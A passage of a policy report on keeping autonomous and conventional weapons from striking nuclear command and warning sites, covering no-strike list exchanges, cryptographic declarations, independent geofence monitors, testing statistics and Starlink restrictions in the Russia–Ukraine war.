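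The ban on attack applies to any nuclear installation in the other country, so an undeclared enrichment plant would keep its legal protection even if it were omitted from the list. But no weapon would carry its coordinates, and the attacker could say it had not known about the site. Mehmood wants the two countries to create a joint commission to consider the status of omitted sites, among other questions. At present they have no body to settle such disputes. During the negotiations, Pakistan asked for a clause requiring regular contacts, but India refused because it feared the clause would lead to inspections.

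The exchange has outlasted several crises. The latest took place on 1 January 2026, less than eight months after the fighting of May 2025. According to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), Pakistan gave its list to a representative of the Indian High Commission in Islamabad, and India gave its list to a Pakistani representative in New Delhi. News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) reports that this was the 35th exchange in a row. Mehmood, writing before the 2025 fighting, found no verified case of either country attacking a site covered by the agreement, though he accepts that outsiders cannot see secret war plans.

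That record is weaker evidence for a list of command and warning sites than it looks. Bombing a reactor would do little to win a short war, and the fallout could reach the attacker's own territory, so both countries would have reason to hold back even without an agreement. The agreement does not cover the sites an attacker would want to hit. Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026) reports that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute judged that the air and missile bases India struck in May 2025 "are likely to have nuclear-related roles".

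Attempts to widen the agreement have failed. India proposed in 1994 and 1998 that it also cover cities and economic targets. Pakistan has much weaker conventional forces and relies on the threat to such targets to deter an invasion. In 1994 it answered that India should also pull back troops, aircraft and long-range artillery, and India declined. India would probably resist a proposal to add command posts, since it is more likely than Pakistan to have the means to attack them with conventional weapons.

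### New START

The United States and Russia exchanged far more detailed information under the New START treaty of 2010. Twice a year, each told the other how many missiles, launchers and bombers were at its declared bases. Between exchanges they notified each other when weapons moved between facilities or left service, and inspectors visited bases to check the figures. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) cites New START as an agreement that calls for coordinates to the nearest minute, the same precision as in the Indian and Pakistani lists of 1999.

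The treaty contained no promise to spare any of these bases. The two countries gave each other lists of prime nuclear targets because satellites had already found the silos, piers and runways, and each wanted to count the other's weapons. The exchange is good evidence that declaring visible sites does little harm. It provides no evidence about hidden ones, because it did not cover command posts or warning radars.

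Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending data, and the United States stopped sharing its own a few weeks later. The treaty expired in February 2026, but each country kept what it had learned. A no-strike agreement could end the same way, leaving each side with the other's site locations after the promises not to strike them had ended. A state should therefore declare only the sites it could accept an adversary knowing about after the agreement collapsed.

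China would be a harder partner. Acton and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Beijing had not yet acknowledged that transparency could have any value. To make one of their proposals more acceptable to China, they designed it to reveal a rough maximum for the number of Chinese warheads but not their locations. The United States and Russia already had a dedicated channel for arms-control notifications, while the United States and China would have to create one. *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Opatowski, 2026), a United Nations compendium of official proposals, includes data exchanges and notification centres among the measures that governments have put forward since 2015.

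### How a state could abuse the list

A government that knows its adversary will spare listed sites has a reason to list non-nuclear ones. It could list a fighter base by claiming that warheads are stored beside the runway, and the adversary might have no way to check. A limit on the number of entries would discourage such claims, since each false entry would take a place that could have gone to a real command post. But if the limit were tight, the choice of entries would reveal to the adversary which sites mattered most.

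The two governments could also let each other challenge doubtful entries. However, a state could have good reasons to keep inspectors out of a command bunker, and the challenger could not tell these from bad ones. Acton and colleagues discuss a similar problem in their plan for inspecting empty warhead stores, which lets the host refuse a visit. They consider this veto a necessary safeguard but think the agreement would probably collapse if either side used it too often.

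A subtler way to cheat is to exaggerate the size of a site. If the owner of a radar declared a perimeter 5 kilometres from its centre instead of 500 metres, the drone's no-strike zone would grow from 6 square kilometres to about 109. The owner should therefore declare only the outline of the buildings and antennas, which satellite images can confirm.

Even an honest list lets the owner shelter artillery inside the zones. An agreement could say that a site loses protection if conventional forces fire from it, but then an adversary could use any battery near a radar as an excuse to attack the radar. An autonomous weapon also could not judge whether the condition had been met. It is better to keep the protection unconditional in the weapon's software and leave any artillery in the zones to crewed forces.

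A state that leaves a site off its list mainly harms itself. If a government declares eight command posts and hides a ninth, its adversary may treat the list as complete and let its weapons attack the ninth like any other headquarters. If the adversary finds the ninth post, it may also suspect that the post was hidden because it is the most important. An agreement can reduce this problem by protecting every site of a given type, as the India-Pakistan text does, and using the list only to help locate them. Each side would then still have to add to its no-strike list any sites that its own intelligence discovered.

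### Sealed declarations

A country can use cryptography to commit to the contents of a list without revealing them. Philippe and colleagues developed their scheme for talks with North Korea, where the United States wanted a full declaration of nuclear sites and Pyongyang feared handing over a target list. The scheme relies on hash functions, which turn any message into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find two messages that give the same string, so someone who publishes a document's hash can later reveal the document and prove that it has not changed.

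If North Korea hashed its whole list at once, it would have to reveal all of it or none. Philippe and colleagues instead cover the map of the country with 151,200 points, one minute of latitude and longitude apart. North Korea would write an entry for every point, saying either what is there or that there is nothing, and hash each entry. Software would then hash these hashes in pairs and repeat until only one was left. Diplomats could carry that final hash to the first meeting on a piece of paper.

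To open one entry, North Korea would reveal its contents and the 18 other hashes needed to recompute the final string. If the result matched, the United States would know the entry had been in the original declaration but would learn nothing about the other points. Each entry can have layers, so North Korea could reveal a site's location and type first and the number of warheads there just before an inspection. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it could name the place, and North Korea could prove whether the declaration included it. A missing site would lead to a special inspection, which gives North Korea a reason to make the declaration complete from the start.

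A no-strike agreement could use the same method to stop either side from adding army depots to its list after a war began and claiming that they had been there all along. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), which applies sealed declarations to individual warheads, also describes zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove that its data obey a rule without revealing the data. A state could in principle use such a proof to show that its sealed list had no more than 50 entries, but not that an entry was really a command post, because the proof covers only what the state wrote down.

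A weapon cannot use the sealed list to avoid sites, though. A loitering munition that searches a forest for military headquarters will attack a reserve command post there even if the post's coordinates are in a sealed declaration held by a foreign ministry. The owner could later open that entry to prove that it had declared the post before the war, but only after losing the post.

Opening an entry before an attack is more useful. In the earlier comparison, the probability of a mistaken attack (a) rises sharply once drones start searching the area around a hidden bunker, until naming the bunker becomes the safer choice. The sealed declaration would show that the owner was not inventing a nuclear site to protect something else. The message would then have to reach the attacker's headquarters, and the new entry the weapons. Drones already flying under heavy jamming would not receive it, so the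 owner would have to decide hours or days ahead.

### Why hashed coordinates do not hide a site

A designer might try to keep the site locations secret by loading the weapon with hashes instead of coordinates. Before attacking, the weapon would work out which 100-metre square its target was in, hash the square's coordinates, and call off the attack if the result matched a stored hash. Anyone who opened the weapon would find only the hashes, which look like meaningless strings.

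Hashing site locations does not protect them, because there are too few possible locations on Earth. Philippe and colleagues point out that a hash hides a message only if the message comes from a very large and unpredictable set. Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, or roughly 15 billion squares 100 metres on a side. An attacker can hash every square and compare the results with the stored hashes. A modern graphics card can easily try a billion squares a second, so it would finish in 15 seconds. One-metre squares would multiply the work by 10,000, but the same card would still finish in under two days.

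The designer could choose a deliberately slow hash function. If each guess took a second, one processor would need about 475 years to try every 100-metre square of land on Earth, but 10,000 processors would need only 17 days. An attacker who suspected one forest of 2,500 square kilometres would have 250,000 squares to try, which a single processor could do in three days. The weapon would have to do the same slow calculation for each square it entered. A missile flying at 250 metres per second crosses a square in 0.4 seconds, so its computer could not keep up.

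Mixing a secret random number into each hash stops an adversary from guessing the locations, and Philippe and colleagues include one in every entry. In their scheme, the declaring state holds the number until it opens the entry. But a weapon would need the number to make its own comparison, and the adversary's engineers could extract it from the weapon and start guessing again.

### Why a question service leaks

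The owner of the sites could keep the list on its own computers and answer queries about whether a single point is protected, so no weapon would need to carry the list. But each answer reveals a little of the list, and an attacker can ask about places it has no intention of striking.

If every protected zone is a circle with a radius of 1.4 kilometres, an attacker who asks about points just under 2 kilometres apart in a square grid will hit every zone at least once. Covering a country the size of Spain, about 500,000 square kilometres, takes some 130,000 questions, or a day and a half at one question a second. Once the attacker has a point inside a zone, it can find the edges to the north, south, east and west by repeatedly halving the search distance. Nine questions locate each edge to within about 5 metres, so 36 more questions reveal the centre of the zone, where the site is.

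The owner could limit the number of questions an attacker may ask each day, but an attacker striking at the pace of the American campaign against Iran would need at least 1,000 a day, and probably many more for weapons that search an area. At 1,000 a day, a week of questions would cover about 27,000 square kilometres, enough to search the places where the attacker already expected to find something.

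False alarms would hide the list better. If the country had 100 real zones covering 600 square kilometres, the owner could also mark a random 1 per cent of its territory as protected. Only about one positive answer in nine would then point to a real site. With a random 10 per cent, it would be about one in 84. But an attacker with satellites could photograph each place and rule out the empty fields. In the second case, the attacker would also have to keep its weapons out of a tenth of the country for no military or humanitarian reason.

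A more basic defect of the service is that an attacker using it would tell its enemy where it planned to strike, minutes or hours in advance, which commanders would not accept.

### A neutral holder

Handing the list to a neutral government or an international body would solve that last problem, since the attacker could ask the holder instead of the enemy. But the answers would still reveal where the sites are. An attacker could ask whether a 2,500-square-kilometre area contained a site, then ask about half of it, then half of that. If the area held one site, nine halvings would narrow its location to about 5 square kilometres. The holder would also become a major target for spies.

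A neutral holder would be more useful for checking entries than for answering questions. Its inspectors could visit a declared command post and confirm to the other side that the entry was genuine without revealing where the post is. This would deal with false claims better than a limit on the number of entries. But it would require a nuclear-armed state to let foreigners into its most secret bunkers, and governments that have refused much less intrusive inspections are unlikely to agree.

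### Lists made from a state's own intelligence

A state can also write the list alone, as the last section assumed, using its own satellite images and intercepted signals. The adversary then discloses nothing and cannot add a false entry or inflate a perimeter. The state can start at once because it needs no agreement. Its list will cover nearly all the large radars, submarine piers and silos, but miss some of the hidden command posts.

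An adversary can't correct a no-strike list it has never seen, but showing it the list would reveal how much the other side knows. If the United States told Russia it was sparing a particular unmarked bunker, Russia would learn that the bunker was no longer secret. It would probably move the staff to a place the list did not cover and look for the leak. A public pledge should therefore name types of site, such as missile-warning radars and nuclear command posts, and give locations only for sites that anyone can see.

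The two governments could then exchange lists of visible sites with accurate coordinates and outlines, since vague ones would enlarge the zones without hiding anything. Each would add the other's hidden sites to its own weapons' no-strike lists as its intelligence found them, without telling the other. Hidden sites on neither side's list would remain exposed to mistaken strikes, and their owners would have to decide, for each site, when drones were close enough that keeping it secret was riskier than disclosing it.

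## Building the limit into the weapon and testing it

A correct list entry protects a radar only if the weapon checks it at the right moment and something on board can stop the attack. Most public evidence on how to do this comes from civil drones and research aircraft, because armies rarely publish test results for their weapons.

### The checks in flight

Suppose one of the munitions from the coastal example is searching for air-defence radars, and the early-warning radar on its hill is inside the search area. To apply the geofence, the software must check whether the munition's estimated position lies inside the stored outline of the site, enlarged by that munition's margin.

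Ray casting, a standard way to test whether a point lies inside a polygon, draws a straight line outwards from the point and counts how many of the polygon's edges the line crosses. An odd number means the point is inside. The winding-number method counts how many times the outline goes round the point, and zero means outside. The methods agree on any properly drawn outline but can disagree on one whose edges cross. For a five-pointed star drawn in one continuous line, ray casting puts the centre outside and the winding number puts it inside. A disagreement in flight therefore suggests a faulty outline, and the software should treat the point as inside.

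Rounding can also give a wrong answer. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, and if the line passes almost exactly through a corner of the polygon, a tiny error can add or remove a crossing. The software may then judge a point in the middle of the zone to be outside it. Titolo, Muñoz and colleagues (2018), in *Eliminating Unstable Tests in Floating-Point Programs*, dealt with such errors in a containment algorithm that NASA developed for drones. They first calculate the largest possible rounding error, ε. The original program checked whether a number was below zero. The new one answers yes only if the number is below −ε, answers no only if it is at least ε, and otherwise returns a warning. A weapon should treat a warning as "inside".

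When the munition finds a radar, the software must check the radar's position as well as the munition's. If the seeker misjudges the direction by 2 degrees, a target 3 kilometres away appears about 105 metres from its true position. With the 200-metre navigation error from the earlier margin calculation, the total error could reach 305 metres. The attack should go ahead only if every point within that distance of the target's estimated position lies outside the zone.

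### A monitor separate from the autopilot

Geofences on commercial drones typically share the autopilot's sensors, processor and operating system, so if the autopilot fails, the geofence fails too, according to Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*. They cite an August 2010 test in which an American Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, stopped responding to commands and entered protected airspace around Washington.

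*SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes NASA's alternative, a small unit that tracks the drone's position independently of the autopilot. Its software is simple enough for engineers to verify much more thoroughly than a commercial autopilot's. The unit sets two buffers around each no-fly zone. The inner one is as wide as the distance the drone could travel after its motors stopped, and the outer one is wider by a factor the operator chooses. Both widen as the drone speeds up. When the drone enters the outer buffer, the unit warns the autopilot, which can still steer away. If the drone reaches the inner buffer, the unit triggers a separate mechanism, such as a parachute or a switch that cuts the motors.

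The NASA team flew an eight-rotor drone at 8 metres per second towards a no-fly zone over a road junction. With everything working, the drone backed away at the first warning, approached again, and backed away twice more at lower speeds. The team then simulated an autopilot failure, so the drone did not respond to the warning and kept going. The unit forced it to land before it reached the boundary. Ancel et al. (2024) describe later flights of small drones whose safety functions also run independently of the autopilot and can start a contingency action automatically or through the pilot.

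Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so their monitor has to plan further ahead. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one on a modified F-16 fighter in September 2024. The software repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, to see how much room the aircraft would have left if it began turning now. If h is that remaining room, the software mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

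command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh).

The constant β determines how early the software intervenes. When h is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has control, but as h falls to 0, λ rises to 1 and the software uses only the backup command. If h were measured in seconds and β were 0.1, λ would be 0.05 with 30 seconds to spare and 0.37 with 10.

Pilots flew straight at the geofence, then tried to roll the aircraft across it, and the software monitor kept them out each time. The monitor passed all 14 tests, which also covered altitude and g-force limits, although the g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the real controls responded in more complicated ways than the modeled ones. The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified aircraft flying in still air. Pilots could also turn off the monitor, but an autonomous weapon's mission software should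 not be able to.

The best place for the monitor's veto is the arming circuit, because software can blend steering commands but must either arm a warhead or leave it safe. The warhead should need a continuous "permit" signal from the monitor, so that it stays safe if the monitor loses power. If the monitor instead sent a signal only to block an attack, a failed monitor would leave the warhead free to arm.

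The permit signal makes the weapon less dependable in ordinary use. If three separate checks each wrongly block 3 per cent of legitimate attacks, the force loses nearly 9 per cent of them. The hardware also takes up payload. The NASA team thought a rugged version of its unit would weigh about 230 grams. A large loitering munition could easily carry that, but a small attack drone would have to give up some range or explosive.

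### Target libraries and forbidden objects

Some weapons already restrict where they search and what they attack. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) reports that the Harpy flies to a preset area and only then switches on the seeker that detects radar signals. A newer version, the Harpy NG, can carry several sets of rules for choosing between targets. Brimstone, a British anti-armour missile, compares radar echoes with stored signatures of vehicles. Its crew can set it to start searching only after it passes a chosen point, which protects friendly troops along the way. It can destroy itself if it finds no match.

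These restrictions limit where the weapon searches but do not protect a site inside the search area. Whether a Harpy-like weapon would attack the early-warning radar on the hill depends on which radars are in its library. Missile-warning radars transmit at much lower frequencies than the radars that guide air-defence missiles, so a library limited to guidance radars would exclude them. Adding low-frequency air-defence radars like the Nebo-U would make a mistaken attack on a missile-warning radar more likely. A cautious designer would leave out radars like the Nebo-U, even though some are useful targets.

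A weapon that uses a camera also needs descriptions of forbidden objects, and a match with one should block the attack even if the object also matches a permitted target. The two matches can have different thresholds. The software might require 90 per cent confidence before treating an object as a target, but only 20 per cent confidence that it is a warning radar before calling off the attack. The low threshold would block more legitimate attacks, but wasting a munition is far less serious than hitting the radar.

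Training the software to recognise forbidden objects is difficult because there are so few of them. Russia has ten Voronezh radars, and most public pictures show them from above, while a drone approaches from the side. Simulated images can make up for some of the missing pictures. Boulanin and Verbruggen reported in 2017 that a shortage of training data hinders target recognition in general, and that false detections rise significantly in bad weather or against a cluttered background. Recognition software has improved since then, but smoke and camouflage still hide the features it needs.

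There is little recent field evidence. Kateryna Bondar reported in a 2025 CSIS study of Ukrainian drones that autonomous guidance on the final approach raised the share reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. The increase mostly reflects resistance to jamming and does not measure how often software picks the wrong object. The Zaporizhzhia drone hit the wall of a building next to its probable target. A weapon can therefore correctly reject a protected site as a target and still hit it while attacking something next door, so the no-attack zone must extend beyond the site.

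### Wrong or unknown positions

In August 2025 a drone crashed in a field in southern Estonia. Estonia's security service thought it was probably a Ukrainian drone that Russian electronic warfare had diverted from a target in Russia. If so, it was tens of kilometres off its route, whereas the earlier margin calculation allowed for an error of 200 metres. In September about twenty Russian drones entered Poland. Belarus said electronic warfare had sent drones off course, but Poland called the incursion deliberate.

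Jamming is easier to handle than spoofing because a jammed receiver can report that it has lost the signal, while a spoofed one may report a false position with high confidence. The main protection is comparing satellite navigation with an independent source and treating both as unreliable if they differ by more than their normal errors. NASA's unit could use a local network of ground transmitters as its second source, but an attacker cannot install one around an enemy radar. A weapon has to rely on what it carries, such as terrain images or inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation.

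Inertial sensors cannot be jammed by radio, but their errors build up. If a sensor's acceleration reading is wrong by a constant amount b, the position error after time t is about

½ × b × t².

An acceleration error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, puts the position estimate off by 18 metres after one minute, 200 metres after 200 seconds and 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes. A drone flying at 50 m/s would use up its 200-metre allowance for navigation error in 10 kilometres. Better sensors drift more slowly but cost more.

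A commander may prefer a weapon that keeps attacking without a reliable position. A radar-homing munition can steer towards a signal without a position fix, and if it aborted its attack whenever it lost satellite navigation, the enemy could protect everything by jamming. But attacking by default when the position is unreliable disables the geofence in the conditions it was built for.

Returning to base suits reusable drones, but it also requires the drone to know roughly where it is, and it sends a lost, armed aircraft towards friendly troops. Aborting is better for a disposable munition. The software should make the warhead safe first, then steer away from the last known direction of the protected site and bring the munition down. An unarmed munition that crashes into a radar could still damage the radar, but much less than an explosion would. If the radio link works, an operator can help,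 and on some loitering munitions operators can stop an attack until a few seconds before impact.

If a drone loses satellite navigation, its software can enlarge the exclusion zone as the position error grows, instead of aborting at once, and allow an attack only while every possible position of the target lies outside the zone. The drone's 1.39-kilometre margin includes 200 metres for navigation error, which leaves 1.19 kilometres before the growing error is added. A drone that loses satellite navigation while circling 30 kilometres from the radar could keep attacking for about 40 minutes before its possible error reached the zone. At 2 kilometres it would have less than seven minutes.

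This rule wastes far fewer munitions than a general abort. Suppose a force flies 10,000 sorties, 30 per cent lose track of their position, and 2 per cent of all sorties come near a protected site. A general abort would end 3,000 sorties. This rule would end about 60, plus some that stayed up long enough for their position errors to reach a protected zone.

### Estimating wrong attacks

The same invented campaign shows how much protection two checks can give. Of the 10,000 sorties, 200 come near a protected site. If the geofence fails 1 per cent of the time, two munitions get past it. If the recognition software then fails to identify the site as forbidden 5 per cent of the time, the expected number of wrong attacks is

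10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.1.

If jamming raises the geofence's failure rate to 30 per cent, the expected number rises to 3. The table assumes that a munition attacks the site whenever both checks fail.

| Situation | Geofence fails | Recognition fails | Expected wrong attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jamming | 1% | 5% | 0.1 | 10% |
| Heavy jamming | 30% | 5% | 3 | 95% |
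| Heavy jamming, no check for forbidden objects | 30% | 100% | 60 | Almost certain |
| Heavy jamming, with attacks blocked near sites when position is uncertain | 3% | 5% | 0.3 | 26% |
| No jamming, but a shared fault defeats both checks on 0.5% of approaches | 1% | 5% | 1.1 | 67% |

If the software detects nine out of ten position failures, as assumed in the fourth row, a good abort rule prevents about as many wrong attacks as cutting recognition failures from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which would probably be much harder.

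Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the checks fail independently, but a single fault can defeat both. If the weapon uses the same camera to navigate by terrain images and to recognise targets, fog can disable both checks. A power fault can stop both programs. A command post unknown to the list-keepers will appear in neither the geofence nor the descriptions of forbidden objects. In the last row, a shared fault on one approach in 200 adds ten times as many wrong attacks as the independent failures do.

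Average failure rates can also hide failures that are concentrated in certain places. Suppose jamming affects one approach in 30 and makes the geofence fail 30 per cent of the time there. The average failure rate is still 1 per cent. If smoke around the same heavily defended places makes recognition fail half the time, the expected number of wrong attacks is about 1 instead of 0.1.

A fault in a list or software version loaded onto every munition is worse still. If the chance of such a fault is 0.5 per cent, the expected number of extra wrong attacks is still one, but the actual number would almost certainly be either zero or about 200, and that many would look deliberate. A force can reduce this risk by introducing new software in stages and having two teams write the geofence and recognition programs separately.

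### What testing can prove

The formula used earlier for strikes on radars also gives the number of trials a designer needs. If a weapon passes n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as roughly 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the weapon fails once, it takes about 47,000 trials.

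The 14 successful tests of the F-16 monitor would support only the claim that its failure rate is below about 19 per cent, even if the tests were independent. They are better evidence than that figure suggests, because the pilots were trying to break the limits, but they cannot establish a rate as low as 1 in 10,000.

Testing each check separately takes far fewer trials than testing them together. A run of 299 successes supports a geofence failure rate below 1 per cent, and 59 successes support a recognition failure rate below 5 per cent. If the two checks fail independently, their combined failure rate is below 1 in 2,000, which would take about 6,000 trials to demonstrate directly. Separate tests cannot establish that independence, so designers also need trials in which a single cause, such as fog or a missing list entry, could defeat both checks.

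Trials may not be independent either. A team could fly 30,000 sorties by repeating 300 combinations of weather, terrain and jamming 100 times each. If a munition's success depends entirely on the combination, the team has in effect run 300 trials, which support only a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Likewise, 59 photographs of ten radars cover only ten radars.

Proof and simulation can cover cases that flight tests cannot. NASA's engineers used a computer proof system to check parts of the containment mathematics, then ran the software on 500 polygons with 200 test points each. Where the code and the mathematical specification disagreed about a point, they checked that the point lay very close to an edge. Dill and colleagues point out that the proofs assume infinitely precise numbers and that a complete guarantee is out of reach. A proof also cannot show that the polygon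 surrounds the right place or that the software receives the correct position.

Trials leave out some conditions of war. Civil authorities restrict jamming because it can affect airliners, so a test range may never reproduce an enemy's jamming. The enemy also changes its methods after seeing the weapon. Munitions age in depots, and tired crews skip steps, as the gunship crew did before the Kunduz hospital strike. Tests may even replace the intended action with a milder one. In some uses the final signal was meant to cut the drone's power, but in many of NASA's flights it made the drone land, because the team did not want to keep wrecking drones.

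A serious test programme would test complete munitions against jamming and false signals in shielded chambers, where the signals cannot affect aircraft. It would cut power to the monitor and confirm that the warhead stays safe. It would also give ordinary units outdated no-strike lists and urgent launch orders, using munitions with inert warheads. These trials would find many faults that repeated flights in good conditions would miss, but they would not prove a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 in war.

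### Retrained models and new software

Recognition software changes often, because an army will want to retrain it when the enemy introduces new vehicles or camouflage. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that repeated tuning for one region can make a model worse in others. A model trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe may perform badly in the tropics. They base their argument on civilian AI research, not on a study of weapons in combat.

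A model could also lose its ability to recognise forbidden objects during retraining without anyone noticing. A model retrained to attack a new mobile radar might also start to identify parts of a fixed warning radar as targets. The developer should keep a set of images and signals from protected sites that is never used for training, and test every new version on it. The American directive on autonomous weapons calls for review after substantial changes, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that it does not define which model updates are "substantial" or specify how often to re-evaluate retrained models.

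A separate monitor greatly reduces this problem. If the geofence and arming circuit run on their own computer, retraining the recognition model doesn't change them, and most of the evidence from their earlier tests still applies. The developer then needs to repeat the recognition tests and check the connection between the two systems. If everything runs as one program, any update could affect the geofence, and the developer might have to repeat the 30,000 trials.

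### Fixed and editable limits

A manufacturer could store the geofences permanently so that nobody could delete one in a hurry, but they would then go out of date. If crews could edit the geofences freely, they could add one for a newly discovered command post within minutes, but they could delete the one around a radar just as quickly.

| | Fixed at the factory | Fixed rule, signed list | Editable by the crew |
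|---|---|---|---|
| A site moves | Unprotected until a refit | Protected after the next update | Protected if the crew enters it |
| A commander wants an entry removed | Impossible without rebuilding the weapon | Needs approval from the list's keeper | Takes minutes |
| The unit loses its network | Keeps working with an ageing list | Keeps working until the list expires | Keeps working |
| The enemy captures a munition | May learn the whole stored list | Learns the sites loaded for that mission | Learns the sites loaded for that mission |

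The middle column is the best compromise for nuclear-related sites. The monitor's permanent memory holds the rule that the weapon cannot arm without a valid list, while the list can change if the keeper has signed the new version. The monitor should also reject a validly signed list that is older than the one it holds, since loading an old list could remove a site added later.

None of these arrangements can stop a determined workshop from removing the limit. Troops who have the weapon can read unencrypted code, as investigators did with the Zaporizhzhia drone, or replace the computer. Encryption and sealed hardware make that harder. Putting the monitor in the arming circuit also helps, because a crew would have to rebuild the part of the weapon that controls the explosive, which is dangerous and easy for an inspector to spot. These measures protect much better against impatient crews than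 against a government that has decided to remove the limit.

Designers should test how often the checks stop a munition that is nowhere near a protected site, and treat a high rate as a safety fault. Soldiers who see one drone in ten fail for no visible reason will look for a way to switch the monitor off.

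## What supplier-imposed limits in the Russia-Ukraine war show

Since 2022 Ukraine has fought with missiles, drones and satellite terminals whose foreign suppliers restricted where or how it could use them. None of the publicly known restrictions singled out nuclear-related sites, and most applied to equipment that people control. Even so, they provide the most evidence on how geographic limits work in a war with a nuclear power. Suppliers set several of these limits because they feared Russian escalation.

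### Starlink near Crimea and Kherson

Ukrainian units use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to send drone video, pass orders and steer drones. SpaceX can switch coverage on or off in hexagonal cells of a few hundred square kilometres each, and soldiers in a cell that is switched off cannot restore it.

In September 2022, Ukrainian sea drones on their way to attack the Russian fleet in Crimea lost their Starlink connection and washed ashore. Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk said that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage that night. Musk replied that he had only refused an emergency request to turn it on. *Elon Musk's biography author Walter Isaacson is already forced to correct one* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that Isaacson accepted this version within days and wrote that the no-coverage policy was older than the attack but "the Ukrainians did not know it". A Washington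 Post correction, quoted in Jalopnik's *Musk Turned Off Starlink In Crimea Before Ukraine Attack On Russia*, put the limit of coverage 100 kilometres from the Crimean coast. Euromaidan Press' *UP* reports that witnesses told Ukrainska Pravda that Musk did block the service during the attack.

In both versions, SpaceX denied service near Crimea, and they differ only on when. If Musk's version is right, Ukraine lost its drones because of a geofence that nobody had told it about. Planners who know where a boundary runs can choose another weapon or target.

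Musk said that granting the request would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". According to Isaacson's book, as summarised by *Fact Check*, the Russian ambassador had warned Musk that such an attack would bring a nuclear response. Isaacson had to correct the book, so this is weak evidence of what Moscow intended. Ukrainian presidential adviser Mykhailo Podolyak replied that the ships Musk had spared later fired cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities.

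The second case is a reported cut in Starlink coverage near Kherson, which Ukrainian troops were then trying to retake. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that Musk had an engineer cut coverage there around 30 September (Insurance Journal, 2025). SpaceX staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection and artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result, though Ukraine later took the town.

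SpaceX called the reporting "inaccurate" but did not say which part was wrong. The outage is well supported because named Ukrainians described it, though one remembered it lasting several hours and another several days. The account of Musk's order comes from anonymous sources, who believed he feared that Ukraine's advance would provoke nuclear retaliation. Putin had threatened on 21 September to use nuclear weapons if Russia's territory was at risk, and some senior American officials also feared nuclear retaliation.

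In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said publicly that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from controlling drones through Starlink, as KSL's *SpaceX admits limiting internet access for Ukraine's military* reports. She did not describe the steps. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital affairs, acknowledged that SpaceX could geofence its coverage but said all the terminals in Ukraine were working properly.

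That limit did not last, or SpaceX did not enforce it. By 2025 Ukraine had fitted Starlink antennas to sea drones and bomber drones, and Insurance Journal could not establish whether this went against SpaceX's wishes. US Senator Jack Reed objected that no private citizen should have the last word on national security, according to Fortune (2023). The Pentagon began paying for Ukraine's service in mid-2023, but this did not settle who could turn it off, as became clear in 2026.

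### The speed limits of 2026

Russian troops had Starlink terminals by 2023, although SpaceX has no licence to operate in Russia. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the terminals came in through third countries, registered to front men. SpaceX could not simply cut service along the front line, because Ukraine's army relied far more heavily on the same coverage cells. Fedorov had said in 2024 that doing so would be "catastrophic" for Ukraine's drones. In late 2025, Russia began mounting terminals on cheap attack drones that searched for targets up to 80 kilometres behind the front.

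SpaceX and Kyiv responded in early February 2026 with a speed limit and a register, or whitelist, of terminals. According to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026), a terminal would reboot if it moved faster than 90 km/h for two minutes. The Jamestown Foundation gives the limit as 75 km/h, so SpaceX may have changed it. A drone flying at 120 km/h would cover 4 kilometres before losing contact with its operator. The register mattered more. SpaceX disconnected every terminal in Ukraine not registered with the government, and owners of several terminals had to bring them to an office in person.

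The whitelist separates friend from enemy by device rather than by place, so it works where the two armies are mixed together. However, many Ukrainian soldiers had bought their own terminals, and some feared that the state would seize any they registered. The effect on Russia was severe at first. In *Don't believe in fairy tales* (Post, 2026), a Ukrainian officer said that Russian drone pilots had gone back to radio, which he could intercept. He expected the Russians to expand their own alternatives in time.

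Later that year, on the night of 14 October, SpaceX imposed a similar speed limit on Ukraine without warning Kyiv. It stopped Starshield, the military version of Starlink, from working above 161 km/h, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) and Mint's *Ukraine says SpaceX's Starlink curbs without warning hamper drone strikes on Russia*. One Ukrainian corps said that it had cancelled some missions and that connections were dropping even at 110 to 120 km/h, for 10 to 20 seconds during which operators could not reach the drones, which kept flying.

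At those speeds, a drone flies between 300 and 670 metres during an interruption. If it relied on its operator to keep it out of the 1.4-kilometre zone from the earlier margin calculation, it could cross almost half of that zone before anyone regained control.

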